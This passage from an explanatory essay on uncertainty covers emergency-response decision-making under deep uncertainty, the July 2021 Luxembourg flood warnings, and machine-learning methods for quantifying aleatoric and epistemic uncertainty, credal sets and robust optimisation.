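The 2017 paper also reports how British government advisers handled uncertainty in workshops built around invented accidents. In the first workshop, the advisers concentrated on a "reasonable worst case", a tool for planning for disasters that may never happen. It shows how bad things might get but leaves out possibilities so remote that preparing for them would waste resources. French and colleagues argue that the advisers had carried this tool over into emergency response without noticing the difference. Once a disaster has begun, responders need to know what each possible action would achieve, and a single worst case doesn't show this.

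The researchers proposed showing the advisers several scenarios instead. Each scenario fixes the deeply uncertain quantities at chosen values, such as when the release starts and whether a weather front arrives. Analysts can then calculate the resulting radiation doses, using probabilities within the scenario where they have them. The analysts do not say how likely one scenario is compared with another.

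Even a crude version produces too many scenarios. The researchers' example has three questions about the weather and three about the release, which gives 2^6, or 64, combinations even with only two answers to each. They suggest that analysts pick four or five that span the possibilities. All of these would probably turn out wrong in detail, since most of the probability lies with the combinations left out.

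A later workshop tried this with four scenarios. In the invented accident, engineers might cap a small early release, but if they failed, a much larger one could follow. A change in the wind might carry the plume out to sea, so the timing of the second release mattered a great deal. The scenarios broadened the discussion, but the advisers soon picked one as their reasonable worst case and concentrated on it. They considered immediate health effects and ignored the possible damage to farming.

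The advisers also confused the chance of a very large second release with the chance that a second release, if it happened, would be very large. If a second release has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and half of such releases would be very large, the chance of a very large second release is 10 per cent. Someone who forgets that the release may not happen will say 50 per cent. French and colleagues did not give these figures, but they found that an error of this kind led the advisers to discuss a much higher chance of serious harm than the evidence suggested. They found the lack of full discussion disappointing, but they still favoured scenarios and thought they could have compared the four more directly in their presentation.

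They also suggested bringing probabilities back after the first few hours, when the cause of the release is clearer. Experts could then estimate roughly how likely the outcome was to resemble the best case, the likely case or one of the worse ones. The researchers wondered whether these categories would be too complex for experts to judge. Still, the proposal shows that they expected some deep uncertainty to disappear during the emergency.

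### Years of preparation

Outside the control room, disaster specialists often use the decision analysts' meaning. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty*, a glossary entry, adopts the 2019 definition about a system, its boundaries and its outcomes. It sets no deadline, and it also includes uncertainty that arises from actions people take as a situation develops.

*Embodied uncertainty* (2016), a paper on living with natural hazards, uses "deep" to mean irreducible. It describes planners who accept such uncertainty, commit to some actions now and set out pathways for later ones, which they can adjust as they learn. A town might build a low flood wall this year on foundations strong enough for a higher one. This plan is useful because nobody expects a study to reveal how bad floods will be in fifty years. The mayor's problem tonight is different because everyone will know by morning which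 hydrologist was right.

Pandemic planners have also borrowed the long-range meaning, which suits the years before an outbreak. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store does not know which disease will come next, how it will spread, or how the public will weigh closed schools against infections. Once an outbreak starts, the ministry may have to decide about schools within days, before anyone has measured how easily children pass the disease on. A few weeks of data might be enough to estimate the missing probability, so this decision fits the 2020 nuclear definition better.

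The two meanings can therefore apply to the same organisation at different times. The nuclear papers and the note from Experts in Uncertainty concern decisions people must make within hours or days, while the glossary and the work on adaptive pathways concern preparation over years.

### Luxembourg, July 2021

Between 12 and 15 July 2021, a slow-moving area of low pressure caused devastating floods in western Europe. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what forecasters and officials in Luxembourg knew and when they acted. PreventionWeb's *Current and future flood risk in Luxembourg* records no reported deaths or injuries there, but about 1,000 people had to leave their homes. Water entered more than 6,500 homes, and Da Costa and colleagues put the insured damage at over €145 million, the highest for any flood in the country's history.

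The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts. Starting on 7 July, some runs showed more than 50 millimetres of rain around Luxembourg on 14 and 15 July. By 12 July, the average of all the runs was above the 99th percentile, an amount of rain the model would normally produce less than 1 per cent of the time.

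Da Costa and colleagues also calculated the centre's Extreme Forecast Index, which compares the ensemble with the model's usual weather for the place and season. Forecasters read 0.5 as a moderate signal of extreme weather and 0.8 as a very strong one. For Luxembourg, the index passed 0.5 by 9 July and reached 0.8 by 11 July. The index is not a probability of flooding. It covered a box roughly three times the size of the country, and could not show which valleys would flood.

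Luxembourg's emergency plans made no formal provision for any of this. According to Da Costa and colleagues, an orange rain warning required 31 to 45 millimetres in six hours or 51 to 80 in a day, and a red one required more than 45 in six hours or more than 80 in a day. The national weather service, MeteoLux, applied these thresholds to a single forecast for a single station, at Findel airport. The water administration issued flood alerts based on river levels, and issued a red alert only once a river had already reached the alert level.

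A rule of this kind discards probabilities even when forecasters have them. Suppose 20 out of 50 runs predict more than 80 millimetres of rain at the airport in a day, while the main forecast predicts 60. The warning will be orange, regardless of the 40 per cent chance of red-level rain. In July 2021, the main forecasts for Findel stayed in the orange range.

On the evening of 13 July, a television presenter told viewers that foreign weather services were talking about 100 litres of rain per square metre (100 millimetres), but that Luxembourg's warnings were still only yellow. The table shows what happened before and after that broadcast. Times are in UTC, two hours behind Luxembourg's summer time.

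| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:00 | MeteoLux issues a yellow rain warning for the next day |
| 13 July, 14:30 | The water administration issues a yellow flood alert |
| 14 July, early hours | Flooding begins |
| 14 July, 07:00 | MeteoLux issues an orange rain warning, valid from 12:00 |
| 14 July, 12:00 | The water administration issues an orange flood alert for the south |
| 14 July, 14:23 | The rescue service sends a text message to municipal officials |
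| 14 July, 17:20 | The water administration issues a red flood alert for the whole country |
| Midnight | The government's Crisis Unit holds its first formal meeting |

MeteoLux never issued a red rain warning, although Findel recorded 74.2 millimetres in twelve hours, more than on any day since measurements began there in 1947. About 12 kilometres away, the station at Godbrange measured 105.8 millimetres in 24 hours, a national record and well over the red limit, but under the plan, only readings from Findel counted. The government's phone app also failed to deliver a scheduled alert because a security certificate had expired.

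The prime minister said afterwards that "no one could have predicted the extent of the flooding". Da Costa and colleagues agree that nobody could have forecast the exact local damage with certainty, but they point out that the signal of extreme rain had been visible for days. They attribute the failure to the rules for issuing warnings, not to deep uncertainty. In their account, a forecast could lead to an official warning only if it came from an authorised source, crossed a fixed threshold and fell within some office's responsibilities, and the ensemble forecasts did not meet these conditions.

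Their evidence supports that reading. Forecasters had a working model of the weather and several days to use it, so the main difficulty was mostly a failure to act on existing probabilities, not the one French and colleagues describe. Da Costa (2026), in *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, adds that uncertainty is usually greatest well ahead of an event, when preventive action would do the most good. Officials who wait for the uncertainty to shrink therefore lose time in which they could have acted.

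It is less clear how much an earlier warning would have achieved. Da Costa and colleagues recommend building the Extreme Forecast Index into the warning rules, but whether 0.8 is a good trigger depends on how often the index gets that high without a flood, which can't be judged from a single flood. Neighbouring countries used broader criteria and issued red alerts on 13 July, but more than 180 people still died in Germany, where over a third of the residents surveyed afterwards said they had received no alert.

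## Deep learning: uncertainty as a number the network reports

Luxembourg's forecasters had probabilities in July 2021 but no way to use them under the country's warning rules. Deep-learning researchers work on an earlier step. They try to make a neural network output a number for how uncertain each prediction is.

The main advantage of a number is that people can check it against what happens. A forecaster who calls tomorrow's temperature "very uncertain" can hardly be wrong, but if she gives a range each day that she expects to hold nine days in ten, and it holds on only six, the error will be clear within a few months.

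An uncertainty estimate for each case is also more informative than an average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is, not how reliable the test is on average. They also mention a self-driving car whose driver died in extremely rare circumstances, the first such death in 130 million miles of testing. The average record before the crash was excellent and did not indicate this danger.

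People can also base rules on the number. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that withhold a prediction when their uncertainty passes a threshold, and others that use uncertainty to detect images altered to fool them. The town could use a threshold to decide when to phone a hydrologist.

### Papers with "deep" and "uncertainty" in the title

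The title of Wang, Luo and colleagues' *Deep Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) resembles the decision analysts' phrase, but its "deep" refers to deep learning. The researchers trained a network to forecast temperature, humidity and wind at weather stations in Beijing, hour by hour until the following day. For each quantity and hour, the network gives a best estimate and a variance. The researchers use these to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a probability they choose in advance.

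The weather records contain temperatures but no variances, so the network has to learn the variances indirectly. During training, it receives a penalty for each forecast:

½ log σ² + (y − u)² / 2σ²

Here *u* is the best estimate, *y* is what happened and σ² is the variance. Suppose the network forecasts 20 degrees and the temperature reaches 23, so the squared error is 9. With a variance of 1, the penalty is 4.5, because the range was too narrow. With a variance of 100, it is about 2.3, because the range was too wide. The penalty is lowest, at about 1.6, when the variance equals the squared error. Over many forecasts, minimizing the penalty trains the network to report larger variances in the kinds of weather where it makes larger errors.

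Wang and colleagues reported that their method was 47.76 per cent more accurate than the conventional forecasts, which it also used as inputs. That figure measures the accuracy of the best estimates, not whether the ranges contained the actual value as often as they should have.

Other titles use "deep" in the same way. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) applies the method of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* to networks that label every pixel of an image. *Deeply Uncertain*, cited in *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), compares ways of quantifying uncertainty in deep-learning algorithms, and its title is probably a pun.

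### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two examples to explain the two usual kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because studying more tosses won't reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle it.

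Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(*Y*|*x*), the variance that remains in the outcome *Y* once the input *x* is known, and call all other uncertainty epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty can have more than one cause. The town's networks might be too simple to represent how water crosses a ridge, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty, or thirty years of storms might be too few to find the networks' best settings, which they call approximation uncertainty.

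The distinction resembles the one Keynes drew between a probability and its weight. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may give a best estimate of 20 per cent but be very uncertain about it because she has little data. More data could change the 20 per cent estimate considerably but would probably not change the 50 per cent one.

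The distinction helps developers who have many unlabelled examples but can pay experts to label only a few. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty worked better than labelling random examples or those with high entropy, a measure that combines both kinds of uncertainty. Labelling examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

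Still, whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how people set up the problem. A die roll is random to someone who sees only the die, but someone with exact measurements of its position and spin could in principle predict it. If the town's networks are given only rainfall, storms that look identical in the data will sometimes flood the river and sometimes not. Adding soil moisture might explain much of that difference, but the networks would then have more to learn from the same thirty years of records, so aleatoric uncertainty would fall and epistemic uncertainty would rise.

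It can also be hard to tell whether something is random. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, asked his audience to continue a series that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and ends, 32 numbers later, at 156. Each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971, so the next number is 74, even though the series looks like noise.

### Where the numbers come from

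A network that sorts images gives a probability for each class, but Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, explain why these probabilities aren't enough to measure its uncertainty. Like the zip-code reader faced with a splattered bug, a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs has to divide its score between them even for a photograph of a cactus. If the photograph shows a cat and a dog together, it might give 0.5 to each, although it has detected both animals clearly.

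Bayesian neural networks address this by considering many possible settings of the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. Here, the designer starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the prior. Training then shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. To make a prediction, the program averages the answers from all the settings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If settings that fit past storms equally well give different answers about tonight, epistemic uncertainty is high.

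Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. One popular method, dropout, runs a single network several times, with different random parts switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, an online literature review, calls this theoretically silly but says it works fairly well in experiments.

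Deep ensembles replace the full range of settings with a few separately trained networks, such as the town's five. The same survey tentatively rates ensembles as the best method but warns that most comparisons use toy problems. Their drawback is the computation needed to train and run several networks. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* gets a similar spread of answers from one network by comparing the predictions it makes at different depths.

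An ensemble can capture aleatoric uncertainty only if its members output probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time and each network outputs only the more likely side. Every network will predict heads, so the ensemble will show no uncertainty even though the coin is nearly fair.

Distance-based methods need only one network and one run. The network's earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers called features, which the final layer uses to make its prediction. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* trains the network first, then fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class of training examples. A new input gets high epistemic uncertainty if its features fall where these distributions have low density. The method measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the network's ordinary output.

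This fails if the network gives strange inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem that researchers call feature collapse. A network that had learned to look only at rainfall would place an eastern storm on top of the western storms with the same rainfall. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tries to prevent this by limiting how far the network can stretch or shrink distances:

K₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

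Here d(x₁, x₂) is the distance between two inputs, d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) is the distance between their features, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops trivial differences between inputs from becoming large ones between features.

Some developers instead train a network to output its own uncertainty about a probability. Hüllermeier describes a proof that the usual method, minimising a penalty on the training examples, can't be relied on to make the network report that uncertainty faithfully. One difficulty is that a flood record shows which nights had floods but not the true probability of a flood on each night.

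Bayesian networks, ensembles and distance-based methods should all give higher epistemic uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. Networks are trained to give the right answers only on the training examples, so their answers can differ elsewhere, and distance-based methods should place unusual inputs far from those examples. Engineers therefore treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Total uncertainty is a less useful sign because it is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Experiments are needed to determine how well epistemic uncertainty identifies OOD inputs in practice.

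### The town's five networks

Researchers commonly use entropy to split an ensemble's uncertainty into the two kinds. For a flood with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when the chance of a flood is 50 per cent and 0 when a flood is certain or impossible. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. To get the aleatoric part, the engineers calculate the entropy of each network's own prediction and average the results. They treat the remainder, called mutual information, as the epistemic part. It measures how much a person would learn about the flood, on average, by finding out which network was right.

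The table applies this to the town's actual forecast and to three others that its networks might have given.

| Flood probabilities from the five networks | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.004 |
| 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.000 | 0.676 | 0.324 |
| All 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
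| All 2 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |

When the networks' predictions range from 10 to 90 per cent, about a third of the uncertainty counts as epistemic, and the engineers would take that as a warning that the storm is unfamiliar. When every network predicts 50 per cent, the total uncertainty is the same but none of it counts as epistemic. An engineer who trusts the formula would conclude that floods on nights like this are a matter of chance and that more data wouldn't help.

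If all five networks give a probability of 2 per cent, the epistemic part is again zero, however unusual the storm is. The formula uses only the five probabilities, so it gives the same result whether the networks agree because they were trained on hundreds of similar storms or because they all make the same mistake. The epistemic part of the town's actual forecast is close to zero, at 0.004 bits, although no eastern storm is on record.

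### Can the two kinds be separated?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether these calculations separate chance from ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other even in a very simple case. Suppose training leaves only two equally plausible models, one giving a flood a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between models, it is at its maximum, which the entropy formula puts at 1 bit. If it is defined by the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. If it is defined as distance from the training data, it can't be judged without knowing how many similar storms the record contains.

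The entropy formula also gives an odd result when training has ruled out nothing. If every flood probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible, the epistemic part is only about 0.28 bits. By this measure, ruling out all but two models more than triples the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier notes that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates more than ignorance.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, its predictions will be off however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better type of model could. Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction breaks down further for chatbots. A vague question creates uncertainty that looks irreducible, but the chatbot can often remove it by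 asking the user what they meant.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on a wide range of methods in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the inputs in the same order. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting out-of-distribution data, for which researchers usually use epistemic uncertainty.

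Some of this overlap may be unavoidable. Gruber and colleagues show that total uncertainty isn't a simple sum of its parts even for a straight line fitted to data. The width of the range for a new prediction is proportional to σ√(1 + *h*), where σ is the noise in the data and *h* is larger for inputs far from the training examples. If *h* is 0.44, the width is proportional to 1.2σ. Noise alone would give σ and estimation error alone about 0.66σ, which add up to 1.66σ. The squares of the two widths do add up to the square of the total, but both widths depend on σ, so noisier data also increase the part that is supposed to reflect ignorance.

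*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty almost equal to the aleatoric part. Another paper with the short title *Position* (2025) argues that popular methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" and leave some of it out. It counts almost 40,000 citations of the most prominent recent papers on separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

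Other researchers think better designs can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (2025) found that its method had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two estimates across its test datasets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained a separate part of a network to estimate each kind and substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks.

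Low correlation alone is weak evidence, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with aleatoric uncertainty. The true quantities may also be correlated, for example if rare storms are both more erratic and less well recorded. *Structural Separation* offers a better argument. Its aleatoric estimates followed ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement among annotators, while its epistemic estimates responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data. This test would be hard to repeat for floods, because each night in the record has only one outcome.

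In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on 13 datasets for which they knew the correct answer. They built each dataset by taking real inputs and generating artificial outcomes from a prior they had chosen. This let them calculate how plausible each explanation was after any sample of data.

For squared errors, their version of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the plausible true values plus the squared gap between the average of those values and the network's prediction. Suppose the town's record is compatible with river levels that average 4 metres and have a variance of 0.25, but the network predicts 3 metres. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.25 + 1² = 1.25. A method that measures only the spread of plausible values will report about 0.25 at best. The estimates from most of the 17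 methods tracked this spread more closely than the full quantity, so they missed errors in the prediction itself.

### More data or different data

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the idea that more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. His example fits the hydrologists' dispute. Suppose either every eastern storm floods the town or none does, with equal probability, and western storms provide no evidence about which is true. The entropy formula then gives 1 bit of uncertainty about whether tonight's eastern storm will flood the town, all of it epistemic. A thousand more years of data on western storms would leave it at 1 bit, but observing a single eastern storm would reduce it to zero.

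Young uses a case like this to prove that researchers cannot both measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that more training data removes. He proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty by whether people need more of the same data or data from somewhere else. This difference still matters if eastern storms are merely rare, because if one storm in a thousand comes from the east, the record will hardly help until it contains about a thousand storms.

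He also proves that an ensemble can miss this kind of uncertainty completely. In one of his settings, a single answer minimises the training penalty, and that answer hedges between the possibilities. Well-trained networks all learn it, so their predictions no longer differ. He tested this with eight small networks on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty was about 0.53 bits. The ensemble's estimate was 0.33 bits early in training and fell to about 0.0005. In the town example, all five networks would output 50 per cent, and the engineers would wrongly attribute the uncertainty to chance.

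However, Young's theorem about hedging applies to networks trained on many related problems, and the town trained its networks on one record. For the single-record case, he analyses simple linear models that fit their data perfectly. How much these models disagree depends on how widely the engineers spread the random starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions without changing what anyone knows about the storm. Young expects practical ensembles to fall somewhere between the two settings. If he is right, the 0.004 bits in the town's forecast may reflect how the engineers trained the networks more than it reflects anything about eastern storms.

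Young anticipates the objection that nobody takes the textbook definition literally, and that "reducible" only means reducible by some kind of data. He replies that engineers build the literal definition into their systems, for example when a program responds to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more of the same data. His reply seems fair. The looser definition avoids the contradiction, but under it the town can't tell from a single epistemic number whether to wait for more storms or send someone to measure the ridge.

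### Is it all just risk?

A follower of Knight could accuse machine-learning researchers of misusing the word "uncertainty". Knight used it only for what nobody can measure, but these researchers measure theirs in bits. Even when it is unclear which of the five networks is right, the entropy formula gives each a one-in-five chance. The follower would call these calculations of risk, and say that labeling them uncertainty encourages people to think they have dealt with what they don't know.

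This criticism seems right for familiar storms, because the engineers can check the forecasts against past floods and get what Knight called a statistical probability. They can't do this for the eastern storm, so a forecast of 2 per cent is closer to what Knight called an estimate than to risk.

A Bayesian would reply, following Ramsey and Savage, that the number measures belief, and a person can have beliefs about the Swahili word as easily as about the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a related argument, that someone who has to decide now may not need to distinguish chance from ignorance. If the mayor's five networks average 50 per cent, well above her 10 per cent threshold, she should evacuate whether their estimates vary widely or are all 50 per cent. The distinction matters if she can wait or find out more, and a Bayesian can then look at how the probability is spread across the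 models.

Wizgall and colleagues go further and argue that only the Bayesian view fits the learner's position. A network might predict the eastern storm correctly by luck. Its error would then be zero, but nobody in the town could know that before morning, so it would be strange to say there was no uncertainty.

The Bayesian reply gives the mayor a reason to use a probability, but not necessarily this one. Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the right answer because they generated the outcomes from a prior they knew. The town has no such prior for eastern storms, and its five networks may not include one that resembles either hydrologist's account. Hüllermeier adds that ignorance is difficult to express in probabilities. Some machine-learning researchers therefore use a set of distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one.

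## Machine learning with sets of probabilities

Suppose the town's five networks had given flood probabilities of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent, which average 50 per cent. An engineer using a credal set would keep every probability from 10 to 90 per cent instead of the average, without treating any as more likely than the others. If all five networks had given 50 per cent, the average would be the same, but the set would contain only that value.

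The mayor could evacuate in either case, because staying is no better than leaving even at a flood probability of 0.1. But she may also have to decide whether to carry the town archive up from the cellar. Say the move costs 1 unit and losing the archive in a flood would cost 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, leaving it there costs 0.8 on average, so she leaves it. Over the interval, the average cost of leaving it runs from 0.16 to 1.44. If she follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule, she goes by the highest average cost, 1.44, and moves the archive. She can also see from the interval, but not from the 50 per cent, that better information might change her decision.

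The position paper *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential* (Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) makes the same point with a roulette wheel. A gambler who has watched the wheel for a year and found it fair gives every number the same probability. A newcomer who averages over all the ways the wheel might be biased arrives at much the same probabilities. Manchingal and Cuzzolin want programs to start from complete ignorance, treating anything as possible, and to narrow the set of possibilities using evidence.

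Manchingal and Cuzzolin concede that hierarchical models, which put probabilities on probabilities, can represent the difference between the two gamblers. But the newcomer would still have to decide how likely each bias is, and has no grounds for doing so.

### From data to an interval

The easiest way to build a set of probabilities is to take the lowest and highest probability that any network in an ensemble gives each outcome. For the town's actual forecast, this gives an interval of 2 to 6 per cent. If all five networks are wrong about eastern storms, the interval is wrong too. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, object that the width of such a set depends on how engineers trained the networks and not on the case being predicted. They trained networks on images of blood cells and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was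 higher for breast scans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four ensemble-based methods scored below 0.05, which means they were usually more uncertain about the blood cells.

Other networks produce intervals directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes credal-set interval networks, in which each weight is an interval instead of a number. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 10, the product lies between 4 and 6. These intervals can grow too wide as they pass through the layers, so the designers rescale them along the way. A final step turns the score intervals into a lower and an upper probability for each class.

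Random-set networks assign belief to groups of classes. For an ambiguous digit, such a network can assign belief to "4 or 9" without dividing it between the two. Ten digits form 1,023 possible groups, so the designers keep only a limited number of useful ones. Manchingal and Cuzzolin show two photographs, of a pelican and a pug, that a standard network misclassified with confidences of 86.9 and 94.95 per cent. A random-set version also misclassified both, but with confidences of only 3.96 and 32.93 per cent. Two chosen photographs are weak evidence, but Manchingal and Cuzzolin also cite larger tests in which set-based methods beat Bayesian networks and ensembles. One or both of them helped write several of the papers reporting those tests.

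Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* that researchers have not agreed on how to construct a credal set. The paper's method uses relative likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model divided by the probability of the same data under the best-fitting model. It keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least some number α between 0 and 1.

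The calculation is short when only one probability is unknown. Suppose the town had recorded *k* eastern storms, none of which caused a flood. The best-fitting flood probability is 0, which gives this record a probability of 1. A flood probability of *p* gives it a probability of (1 − *p*)^*k*. The engineers therefore keep every *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*k* ≥ α, so the highest plausible flood probability is 1 − α^(1/*k*).

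| Harmless eastern storms on record | Highest plausible chance of a flood, α = 0.15 | Highest plausible chance of a flood, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 85 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 8 | 21 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 20 | 9 per cent | 14 per cent |

The lower end of the interval is 0 in every row. With no eastern storms on record, the set contains every probability, which seems a fair description of what the town knows. If eastern storms come once a century, the town would need two thousand years to reach the last row.

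Large networks have too many possible settings to check in this way. Hofman and colleagues start from one trained network and raise or lower its score for a class until the relative likelihood falls to α. This needs no retraining, whereas the other methods they tested often need about ten networks. Those methods were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. A further drawback for the town is that the method shifts the score by the same amount for every storm. Thirty years of western storms would allow only a small shift, so the interval for eastern storms would probably be narrow too.

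Löhr and colleagues instead count only the training examples whose features resemble those of the new case. Their set contains every distribution *p* that satisfies

KL(*p̂* ‖ *p*) ≤ log(1/α) / *e*.

Here *p̂* is the best estimate from the similar examples, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and *e* is the amount of similar evidence. Halving the evidence doubles the limit. This method scored 0.98 on the blood-cell and breast-scan test. The method depends on the network's features, as the researchers acknowledge, so feature collapse could lead the engineers to count plenty of evidence where they have none.

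### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation applies similar caution during training. Engineers ordinarily look for the network settings θ with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how bad a prediction was. In the robust version, they look for the settings that minimise

max over *Q* with *D*(*Q*, *P̂*) ≤ ρ of E_*Q*[loss(θ)].

*P̂* is the distribution of the training data, *D* measures how far another distribution *Q* is from it, and ρ is the largest distance the engineers allow. E_*Q*[loss(θ)] is the average loss if the data came from *Q*. The engineers therefore train the network to minimize its average loss under whichever distribution within distance ρ of *P̂* makes that loss largest.

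For example, suppose a network has a loss of 1 on eight storms, 6 on a ninth and 10 on a tenth. Its average loss is 2.4. If *Q* may give any storm up to five times its original weight, the worst *Q* puts half the weight on each of the two bad storms, and the average loss rises to 8. This is the average loss over the worst fifth of the storms. Statisticians call such an average the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

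Reweighting can't help with a storm that isn't in the data, because multiplying its weight of zero by five still gives zero. Some versions use a different distance, so the worst case can include slightly altered storms, for example ones with more rain. An eastern storm may still be further from the data than any ρ the engineers would accept.

Löhr and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated emergency department. A program had to choose what to do with each patient, at these costs:

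| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The researchers kept only about 6 of 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms in the training data. They compared an ordinary network, two networks trained to reduce their worst losses, and their own method, which applies a worst-case rule to a credal set. Their method reduced the CVaR of the costs from the ordinary network's 10.2 to 6.7. It raised the average cost by about a fifth, from 1.63 to 1.97, because it took more precautions with patients who turned out not to need them.

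The benefit depended on the sets having a suitable width. When the researchers applied the same worst-case rule to the ordinary network's single distribution, or to sets from an ensemble, the program sent nearly everybody to intensive care and the average cost was about three times as high. They also varied the number of unusual septic patients in the training data, and their method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 for every number they tried. With no such patients, one of the networks trained on its worst losses did as badly as the ordinary network. With 30, the ordinary network improved to 7.4 and the ensemble's sets did slightly better than the researchers' sets. The method helped most when evidence was scarce, though the researchers had designed the simulation to make it scarce.

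### Decisions in sequence

Many programs have to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a robust Markov decision process, a set of probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*) replaces the single distribution for each state *s* and action *a*. The value of a state is then

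*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The program picks the action that does best when the probabilities are as unfavourable as the set allows.

Löhr and colleagues built a driving task that shows the effect. A car can reach its goal in 8 steps by crossing three dangerous cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash. This route earns 20.4 points on average but ends in a crash about 27 per cent of the time. A detour of 26 steps always earns 14 points. The program has to plan without the crash probabilities, using a fixed record in which each dangerous cell appears between 1 and 50 times.

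They used the relative likelihood rule with α = 0.15, so the first column of percentages in the flood table applies here too. After one crash-free observation of each dangerous cell, the crash probability could be as high as 85 per cent, and the short route could be worth as little as about −10 points. After 20 crash-free observations, the crash probability is at most 9 per cent and the short route is worth at least about 21 points. A program that followed the formula above would take the detour at first and the short route later.

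The researchers' program combined the credal set with CVaR to plan for the worst tenth of drives, so it never took the short route and never crashed. A program that used CVaR with the observed crash rates drove straight across the dangerous cells as long as no crash had been recorded, because its estimate of the risk was zero.

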